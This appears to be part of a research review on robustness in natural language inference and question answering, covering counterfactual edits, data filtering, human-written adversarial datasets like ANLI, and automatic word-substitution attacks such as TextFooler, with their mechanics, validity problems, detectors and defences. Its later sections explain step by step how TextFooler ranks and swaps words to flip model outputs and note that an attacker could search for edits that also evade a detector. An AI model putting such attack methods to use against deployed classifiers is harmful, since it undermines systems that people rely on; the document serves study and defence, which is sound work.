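| Original | The two children near the lady are eating something. | entailment |
| Training edit | The two children near the lady are drinking something. | contradiction |
| Test | The three children near the lady are eating something. | contradiction |

The training edit changes only the original's verb and label. The word "two" appears once with each label, just like "sports movie" in the film reviews, so a model trained on such pairs learns that numbers don't matter and gets the test example wrong. With ordinary data, it might have learned to use numbers as well as verbs, since some people write a contradiction by changing the number.

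Joshi and He formalise this with a linear model and two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An example has a real feature that editors change, a real feature that they leave alone, and a spurious feature. On average, the features equal $y\mu_1$, $y\mu_2$ and $y\mu_s$. An edit reverses the label and the first feature only. In a dataset that is half original and half edited, the average product of the label and each feature is

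$$\tfrac12\mu_1+\tfrac12\mu_1=\mu_1,\qquad \tfrac12\mu_2-\tfrac12\mu_2=0,\qquad \tfrac12\mu_s-\tfrac12\mu_s=0.$$

Neither of the last two features now helps predict the label, and the trained model gives both a weight of zero. This is the desired result if editors change every real feature. But Joshi and He prove that if editors change too few, the model can do worse than one trained without any edits when the spurious feature changes.

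They then sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them originals and half edits of one type. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75% | 75% | 77% | 74% | 69% | 66% |
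| Word replaced | 80% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Words inserted | 68% | 79% | 71% | 66% | 55% | 70% |
| Phrase replaced | 77% | 76% | 75% | 71% | 67% | 70% |

Training on replaced words raised the score on that type of edit by almost five points and lowered the score on each of the five other types by three to six. Some of these scores have standard deviations of four or five points, so the individual losses are uncertain, but all five scores fell. Training on insertions lowered the score on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, lowered the other scores less.

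The same experiment gave a better result on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Training on replaced words improved accuracy on all four other types of edit tested, by 2 to 12 points. Edited examples made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the features that editors left alone could still predict the label in most of the data, which may be why the edits did so little harm.

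Joshi and He found that increasing the number of edit types while keeping the amount of data fixed raised accuracy on MNLI, as expected if narrow edits are the problem. But training on edited data beat training on ordinary SNLI data only below about 2,000 examples, and the result also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on edited data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data, perhaps because a better pretrained model can learn more of the relevant features from ordinary examples.

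Editors also take shortcuts, such as adding "not" to make a contradiction. Negation predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI examples whose hypothesis is negated but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. This supports Huang and colleagues' guess about why their models did badly on the negation test. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment, but models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS.

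The better results for film reviews are compatible with all this. A review can express an opinion in many places, so editing one can change many relevant features at once, while an edit to an NLI hypothesis often changes only a word. The review experiments were also small, so the advantage might shrink with more data. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on 19,000 ordinary reviews, but did not report how those models did on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp.

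Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, dropped the requirement of minimal edits. They used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while changing the sentiment. Adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification both in and out of domain, in some settings more than adding human edits did.

### Adding data or removing it

Discarding the examples that follow a dataset's cues also changes its balance. AFLite, a popular filtering method, trains many weak classifiers on small parts of the data and removes the examples that they classify easily. Unlike the deletions that Gururangan and colleagues warned about, it doesn't rely on a single classifier or a list of words.

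Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared filtering with three alternatives. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI alone, on SNLI plus MNLI, on SNLI plus randomly altered copies of its examples, on SNLI with a version of Learned-Mixin, and on the 10% of SNLI that AFLite kept. The HANS and GLUE columns show the average of the paper's scores across each test's categories. The last column shows accuracy on SNLI examples that were automatically altered, for example with typos or synonyms.

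| Method | SNLI | HANS | GLUE diagnostics | Stress: competence | Stress: distraction | Stress: noise | Altered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI alone | 89.6 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| MNLI added | 87.8 | 50.8 | 62.4 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Altered copies added | 87.2 | 50.7 | 62.2 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | 81.8 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
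| Filtered | 62.6 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 79.1 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 64.3 |

All four methods improved scores on HANS and the competence tests, but none did on the distraction or noise tests. The gains on the GLUE diagnostics were tiny. Filtering raised scores there by two points on examples that require world knowledge but lowered them by almost four on examples about who did what to whom.

Filtering had the highest average across the paper's ten out-of-distribution scores, at 65.8% compared with 61.7% for SNLI alone. But the entire gain came from the three HANS scores. The filtered model did no better on the other seven than the model trained on SNLI alone, and it lost 27 points on SNLI.

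Gokhale and colleagues also conclude that filtering badly damages robustness to altered inputs, because the filtered model scored 64.3% on them and the ordinary model 79.7%. But the filtered model scored only 62.6% on unaltered SNLI, so its low score reflects poor accuracy on SNLI in general. The alterations didn't reduce its accuracy, whereas they lowered the ordinary model's by ten points. In a separate test, an attack needed nearly as many queries on average to fool the filtered model (51) as the ordinary one (54).

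Filtering also removes 90% of the data, and the NLI experiments don't include a random 10% sample for comparison. The researchers made that comparison only for images of handwritten digits, where models trained on the random sample did better out of domain.

In question answering, however, filtering lowered accuracy on other datasets. BERT trained on Natural Questions gave exactly the right answer to 32.9% of questions from six other datasets without filtering and 21.4% with it. Adding five more question-answering datasets to the training data raised the score to 42.7%, by far the largest improvement of the four methods.

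### New examples from language models

A language model can also write new training examples instead of editing old ones. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs and then replaced up to 500 of them for each label, keeping the total at 10,000.

The first experiment replaced ordinary pairs with other SNLI pairs that the fine-tuned model had got wrong. Average accuracy on six hard out-of-distribution tests barely changed, from 59.6% to 59.4%. Accuracy rose seven points on a test of causes and effects but fell almost five on hypotheses that the premise only implies.

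Replacing them with pairs written by the language model worked better, especially on easier tests from other sources. The first generated pairs were often too simple, so the researchers asked for four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depend on several parts of the premise. These more complex pairs improved results on both the easy and the hard tests.

Fine-tuning had itself reduced robustness. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the hard tests before fine-tuning on SNLI and about five points lower afterwards. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 76.9% to 65.9%. Both still did much better than DeBERTa-large, which scored 48.4% after training on all of SNLI.

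## Examples written by people to fool a model

Most of the counterexamples described so far target a weakness that researchers already knew about. Another approach is to pay people to find a model's errors by trying one sentence after another until the model gives a wrong answer. Training on such examples usually helps a model with other examples that people wrote to fool models. In the best-controlled experiment, however, it helped less on most other tests than training on the same number of ordinary examples did.

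### Three rounds against BERT and RoBERTa

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to build the ANLI dataset. A writer receives a short passage and a label, writes a hypothesis to fit the label, and sees the probability the model gives to each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model is wrong, two other people check the writer's label, and a third breaks any tie. The writer earns a bonus if they confirm the label.

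One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." It contradicts the passage, but the model predicted entailment.

In the first round, the writers attacked a BERT-large model trained on SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues then switched to RoBERTa-large and added the first round's examples to its training data, along with FEVER, a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI. For the third round, they also added the second round's examples and drew passages from news, fiction and speech as well as Wikipedia. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error was 18% in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

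The training sets total 162,865 examples and include attempts that didn't fool the model. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors, balanced so that guessing gives 33% accuracy.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT | + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
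| BERT | + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT | + all rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | + FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | + FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | + FEVER and all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

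BERT scored zero on the round 1 test because the test consists of examples it got wrong. Adding a round's examples to the training data raised BERT's score on that round's test by 13 to 44 points, but raised its scores on later rounds much less. After training on rounds 1 and 2, BERT scored only at chance on round 3.

Some of the gain may come from cues in the hypotheses. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the data but gave it only the hypotheses, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. On rounds 2 and 3, that is within three points of the version that is also given the passage. They conclude that these tests are too hard for current models to beat a hypothesis-only guess. But a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored close to chance on all three rounds, so the extra 10 to 17 points must come from cues in the new training data. The full model could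 be using the same cues, although, as with SNLI, similar scores don't prove that it does.

### Effects on other NLI tests

Nie and colleagues report that replacing ordinary training data with the same amount of ANLI data improves results even on SNLI and MNLI. But the changes they report on those two datasets range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.5, so it's safer to say that the replacement did no harm.

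Nie and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on the stress tests of Naik and colleagues, with and without ANLI in its training data. Adding ANLI raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and accuracy on antonyms by four to five points. Scores on negation, word overlap, length and spelling errors changed by 0.6 points or less. The numerical gain is plausible because over 30% of the examples in each of ANLI's first two rounds involve numbers or quantities. It is also large even given how much RoBERTa-large's scores on this test vary between runs. So training on ANLI did transfer to a skill that the people who wrote its examples had often tested.

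RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MNLI, slightly higher than the 85% to 86% that Stacey and colleagues got by training RoBERTa-large on all of SNLI. SNLI has more than three times as many examples, but its photo captions resemble MNLI's passages less than ANLI's passages do, which could also explain the difference. Testing whether the attempt to fool a model mattered would require a second group of people to write hypotheses for the same ANLI passages without a model.

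### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned online workers to write reading-comprehension questions while trying to fool BERT-large, while trying to fool ELECTRA-large (another BERT-style model), or with no model present. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 wrote questions. The three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and each group wrote about 50,000 questions.

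Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. Those asked to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question on which the model's answer had an F1 below 40%, so they could double their pay. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all the work of anyone with an error rate of 20% or more in this check.

The researchers then built three training sets, each with the same number of questions about any given passage. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set contained those two, the second contained two picked at random from the same five, and the third contained two picked at random from the ordinary questions. Each set had 11,330 questions, and the corresponding sets for ELECTRA each had 14,556.

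Comparing the second and third sets isolates the effect of asking people to fool a model, whether or not they succeed. Comparing the first and second isolates the effect of keeping only the examples that fooled it.

Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the reference answers after training on the sets collected with BERT. The first three tests are earlier datasets that Bartolo and colleagues collected by having people fool a model. The others are the 12 datasets of MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalisation in question answering.

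| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| **Average of these three** | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RelationExtraction | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
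| RACE | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| HotpotQA | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| **Average of these 12** | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions beat training on ordinary ones by about nine points on tests that people had written to fool a model. On the 12 MRQA datasets, training on ordinary questions did better than training on random adversarial ones on nine, and better than training on only the successful ones, which had fooled the model, on 11. The other two models, BERT and ELECTRA, showed the same order on average. BERT averaged 23.4% on MRQA when trained on successful questions, 30.2% when trained on random adversarial ones and 33.2% when trained on ordinary ones. The corresponding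 averages for ELECTRA were 29.5%, 34.5% and 35.9%.

The main exception, DROP, partly supports the rule, since people wrote its questions to fool a model too. DROP also tests numerical reasoning, which 18 of 100 random adversarial questions required, compared with seven of 100 ordinary ones. But RoBERTa scored 34.7% on DROP after training on 11,300 examples from Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to fool a model. The large gap on DROP therefore reflects the poor result from training on ordinary questions as much as any special benefit of the adversarial ones.

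In practice, someone with adversarial questions would probably add them to existing training data. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on MRQA after training on the original 23,100 examples from Natural Questions. Adding the random adversarial questions raised this average to 47.0%, and adding the ordinary questions instead raised it to 47.7%. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered the average from 46.6% to 42.2%.

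Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT changes the mix of questions. Far fewer of them began with "when", for instance, presumably because BERT was good at dates. This selection may also raise the share of questions with a wrong answer marked, because a question counts as having fooled BERT if the worker marks the wrong answer and BERT finds the right one. About 27% of the questions written against BERT fooled it. If 5% of all the questions written against BERT had a wrong answer marked, and BERT's answer differed from it every time, these would make up 18% of the questions that fooled it. Kaushik and colleagues don't report the actual error rate in each set, so this is only a possible explanation.

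### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomised study collected data once, against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial collection is useful when it continues for longer. They used ten passages and the same two labels as HANS. In each of 20 rounds, each of three groups of workers wrote 550 hypotheses. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa-large model, and one tried to fool a RoBERTa-large model that the researchers retrained after every round.

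After other workers checked every hypothesis, about 7,000 to 7,700 remained per condition. For the final test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten passages without using a model. They kept 979 after online workers checked the labels.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary hypotheses produced the most accurate model, but they then lost this advantage. After 20 rounds, the data written against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary data gave about 79%. The data written against the unchanging model gave a result between these two, and all the differences were statistically significant. People averaged 93.2%.

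The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied. They also contained fewer cues to the label, since a model given only the hypothesis scored 70% on the data written against the retrained model and 75% on the ordinary data. But they took longer to write and check, and cost about twice as much per example.

The number of rounds differed from the randomised study, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even writers facing an unchanging model produced better data than writers without a model. The studies differed even more in the amount of data per passage. Wallace and colleagues had about 690 training examples for each passage, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three. When a passage needs hundreds of examples, writers without a model probably start to repeat themselves, and having to fool a model pushes writers to find something new.

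The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues asked new questions about the passages used in training, whereas MRQA consists of other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on HANS and the mismatched half of MNLI, training on any of the three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, no better than that of the model they had started from. The two studies therefore conflict much less on transfer to other datasets than their headline results suggest, since neither found a general advantage for adversarial data. Wallace and colleagues hope that the same procedure with many more passages would produce one, but their experiment can't establish that.

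### Is the test fair to the model it was built against?

A test made of one model's errors is hard for that model. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first scores zero and the second scores 90%. A test made only of the second model's errors would reverse the result, although neither model is better.

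Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to tests built from a model's errors because a new model can rank higher by making either fewer errors or merely different ones, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. They also argue that collecting only errors leaves out whatever the attacked model already does well. If that model handles negation perfectly, for example, the test will contain few examples that depend on negation, and a new model that fails on them will score only slightly lower.

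Nie and colleagues' results show part of this problem. After training on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa outscored BERT by four points on MNLI but scored lower than BERT on rounds 2 and 3, whose examples were written to fool RoBERTa. According to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), writers eventually converge on kinds of reasoning that are especially hard for the model they face.

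Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a wider range of models on ANLI. Most scored near chance on rounds 2 and 3. The largest DeBERTa models did better, while RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance. Only two of the tested models were ones that ANLI's writers had tried to fool, so the study drew no firm conclusion about human-written tests.

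They have stronger evidence about automatic filtering, because they could vary which model the filter targeted. They adapted AFLite to remove easy examples from the test sets of MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, using each of 18 models in turn to decide what was easy, and then ranked all 18 on every filtered set. Almost every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained network, and none rose. Filtering also made the tests harder for every model. With the strongest model as the filter, none scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI examples. But human annotators agreed less on the examples that remained, so some of the difficulty may come from disputed labels.

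Nie and colleagues anticipated this objection and, for each attempt in rounds 2 and 3, picked a model at random from several RoBERTas that differed only in their training seed, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of one run. Because the RoBERTas still scored below chance, Nie and colleagues argue that the weaknesses belong to the whole class of model. Their result answers the objection about a single run but does little to answer the one about related models, because all the copies came from the same pretrained network. They acknowledge that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet seem to have different weaknesses, and suggest using more diverse groups of models in future rounds. They add that researchers can always collect another round if a test becomes too easy.

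Being tied to one model seems to matter less for training data. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, which none of their writers had tried to fool. It scored 85.8% when trained on the data written against the retrained RoBERTa and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data. Roughly half of RoBERTa's own gain therefore carried over to ALBERT.

Bowman and Dahl see a place for competitions in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Each system is then attacked separately, as in automatic word-swapping attacks. The falling success rate of ANLI's writers is a rough measure of this kind, but rounds are comparable only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult.

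### ANLI scores of later models

Stacey and colleagues include ANLI among their hard tests. They trained the BERT-style models in this table on all of SNLI and the three language models on 10,000 SNLI examples. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI matched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 85.8 | 42.9 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| DeBERTa-base | 92.6 | 84.7 | 40.3 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
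| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 87.8 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 87.0 | 63.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 86.9 | 66.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 88.3 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |

The first two rows fit the fairness objection. RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-base tie on SNLI, and RoBERTa-large is slightly ahead on MNLI and on round 1, where writers tried to fool BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, where they tried to fool RoBERTa, DeBERTa-base is ahead by 4.7 and 3.5 points.

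But a bias against RoBERTa can't explain why the language models scored much higher, since they also beat DeBERTa-large by 10 to 24 points while scoring about the same on SNLI. Some of their pretraining data may have included ANLI, as Stacey and colleagues note. But fine-tuning on SNLI lowered the average scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on the hard tests, half of which are ANLI rounds, so these figures may understate what the models could do before fine-tuning. All three models are older than the leading models of 2026.

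Stacey and colleagues showed that a model can improve on ANLI without training on it. When they replaced some of Gemini's SNLI training examples with the more complex pairs that Gemini had generated, its scores on ANLI's three rounds rose to 76.3%, 66.7% and 64.2%, even though those pairs weren't written to fool a model. Because they used ANLI only for testing, their results don't show whether training on it would help a newer model on other datasets.

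## Word-substitution attacks and the defences against them

Researchers can fool a model automatically, using a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such program, TextFooler, which reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%. Results like this exaggerate the model's weakness, because many of the edits also change the right answer. Defences help, but less so against kinds of edits the defender did not anticipate.

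### How TextFooler works

TextFooler can send texts to the model and see the probability of each label, but it has no access to the model's parameters. It begins by measuring how much each word matters. If $F_y(X)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ for the text $X$, the importance of a word $w$ is the drop in that probability when the program deletes the word:

$$I_w = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

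If the deletion changes the model's answer, the program also adds the rise in the probability of the new answer. It skips common words such as "the" and "when", then works through the others from most to least important.

For each word, TextFooler finds up to 50 neighbours in a collection of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps those with the same part of speech, tries each one in the text, and uses a separate network to check that the new text is similar enough to the old one. If any remaining candidates change the model's answer, it picks the one among them that keeps the text most similar, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

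The table shows the effect on BERT-base, using 1,000 test examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words replaced | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
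| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI, matched half | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

For the single sentences, the attack success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 87%. Ranking the words accounts for much of this success. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the sentences right.

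The edits are also tailored to the model under attack. BERT correctly classified 88% to 90% of the edited IMDB reviews that had fooled two older models, and 59% to 68% of such examples from SNLI.

### Does the right answer survive the edit?

An attack's success rate is valid only if the edits leave the correct labels unchanged. Jin and colleagues checked this by asking people to label 100 edited examples from each of two datasets. These labels matched those of the original texts for 92% of the film sentences and 85% of the SNLI examples. In the paper's NLI example, a premise about a kid running in a red hat entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the correct label.

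Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found more serious problems. They showed people the original and edited reviews side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), averaged 2.70. In one successful attack on BERT, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This edit changed BERT's verdict from positive to negative, and it would presumably change most people's verdict too.

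Jin and colleagues had also tested meaning by asking judges whether the original and edited sentences were similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges gave the edits 0.91 for film sentences and 0.86 for SNLI. However, Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. On the other hand, preserving the meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the label. A review can lose a good deal of its meaning and still be favourable, so we can't infer from an average of 3.28 how many labels changed.

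Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. They required replacement words and whole texts to be much closer to the originals, and rejected any edit in which a grammar checker found a new error.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
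| Meaning preserved, stricter limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, stricter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Stricter limits exclude valid edits too, so invalid edits don't necessarily account for all 80 points of TextFooler's lost success on MNLI. One review calls a film "a passable date film". TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "passable" to "presentable", which seems acceptable to me, but the stricter version found no acceptable edit for that review. In another review, the stricter version accepted a change from "clever bits" to "clever traits", though "traits" isn't really a synonym for "bits". The two success rates are better read as low and high estimates of how often this kind of search can find a valid edit.

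Most of the gap between them comes from the stricter limit on the similarity of individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate on MNLI rose from about 14% to 82.7%. Removing only the limit on the similarity of whole texts raised it to 44.4%, and removing the grammar check raised it by about a point.

This also undermines comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for the 2018 attack, which searches with a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search, at 95.0% compared with 91.1% under the original limits and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the stricter ones, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's reported advantage had come from accepting worse edits. *Elephant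 in the Room* (2020) evaluates several attacks and also finds that most fool the classifiers but often produce unnatural text and fail to preserve the original label.

### Nine in ten rejected

The most alarming figure on validity comes from *Adversarial GLUE*, in which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that only about 10% of their generated examples passed the checks. They built adversarial versions of five GLUE tasks using 14 attack methods. They ran the automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas, and kept only examples that fooled all three. They also discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each example, and at least four had to agree on the original label.

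The other 90% includes examples that failed because the annotators disagreed with each other, not because the edit had changed the right answer. People disagree about some unedited NLI pairs too. Requiring examples to fool all three models probably also raised the share of invalid ones. An edit that turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one will change every competent model's answer, so all three will seem to have been fooled. A valid edit has to exploit a weakness that all three models share, which is harder. The 90% is therefore not a good estimate of how often a single attack on a single model produces an invalid example.

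ELECTRA-large, which the attacks had not targeted, averaged 41.69 on the examples that passed, compared with 93.16 on the ordinary tasks. This is some of the best evidence that models are vulnerable, since people had confirmed the labels. However, only about half of the benchmark's 4,978 examples come from word-level edits. The rest include paraphrases, irrelevant additions such as web addresses, and examples from ANLI and AddSent. Its builders also chose automatic edits that had fooled other models, so the score measures how well ELECTRA handles unusually hard examples, not how often an attack on it would succeed.

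### A stricter success rate

Gupta and colleagues propose adding two conditions to the success rate. Let $C$ be the set of examples that a model originally gets right. For each example $x$ in $C$, let $x'$ be the edited version, $f$ the model's answer and $y$ the right answer. The usual rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \neq y(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The stricter rate is

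$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \neq y(x),\; y(x') = y(x),\; d(x') = \text{real}\big].$$

The edit must leave the right answer unchanged and escape notice by a detector. Gupta and colleagues built the detector by fine-tuning BERT-base to distinguish ordinary examples from ones that TextFooler had edited. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the right answer had changed.

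Researchers ran five attacks on 19 models, using 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on MNLI, was 94.9% by the usual measure and 6% by a stricter one. On MNLI, three of the five attacks changed the right answer in about 40% of cases on average, and an attack called BAE did so even more often.

The following count of 100 examples shows how the rate could fall so far. The 40 label changes are an assumption based on that average, because Gupta and colleagues don't break down the GPT2-XL result.

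| Condition | Examples remaining |
|---|---|
| Model is right before the attack | 100 |
| The attack changes the model's answer | 95 |
| The right answer stays the same | 55 |
| The detector does not notice the edit | 6 |

The usual attack success rate is 95% and the stricter rate is 6%. Without a detector, the stricter rate would be 55%, which is still very bad for the model. The stricter rate therefore combines how often the model makes a mistake on a valid edit with how often a detector would catch that edit. Only the first measures whether the model itself has become more robust.

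This test was also easier for the detector because it had been trained on TextFooler's edits. Its success against other attacks is more impressive. On MNLI it caught between 40% and 84% of the valid edits from each attack except BAE, for which it caught a smaller share. It reduced the success rate of DeepWordBug, which changes characters instead of whole words, by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI and 20.3 on AG News. However, none of the attacks were designed to evade the detector. An attacker who could query it might keep searching until an edit fooled both the detector and the model.

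The detector also flagged ordinary inputs, including 6.6% of unedited MNLI examples and 0.8% of those from AG News. If a system received 1,000 inputs like those in MNLI and ten were attacks, the detector would raise about 65 false alarms and catch at most ten attacks. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate alongside the strict success rate, because a detector that flagged everything would reduce the success rate to zero.

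These measurements are rough. With 100 examples, a rate of 6% has a 95% interval of about 3% to 12%. Gupta and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4 is wrong about the label 10% to 20% of the time. If it misjudges 15% of both changed and unchanged labels, a measured rate of 40% implies a true rate of about 36%, so the MNLI result still holds. On AG News, however, the measured rates of label change run from 11% to 32%. A 10% error rate would produce a measured rate of about 10% even if no label had changed, so the lowest of these rates could be almost entirely due to error.

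Edits that change the correct label will matter more as models improve. A perfect model would change its answer only when the correct answer changed, so an attack would keep searching until it found an edit that changed the correct answer or ran out of options. Every success against such a model would be invalid, but the success rate as usually measured could still be high.

### Training on the attack's own edits

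The simplest defence is to run the attack on the training data, add the edited texts with their original labels, and train again. Jin and colleagues tried this with BERT. When they attacked the retrained model, its accuracy was 18.7% on the film sentences, up from 11.5%, and 8.3% on SNLI, up from 4.0%.

Even this small gain may not be real. Morris and colleagues repeated the film experiment with five seeds and found no significant change in robustness. Robustness varied considerably between seeds and even between epochs of the same run, and they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model of each kind and happened to see an improvement. "Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples" also reports that adversarial training did not help.

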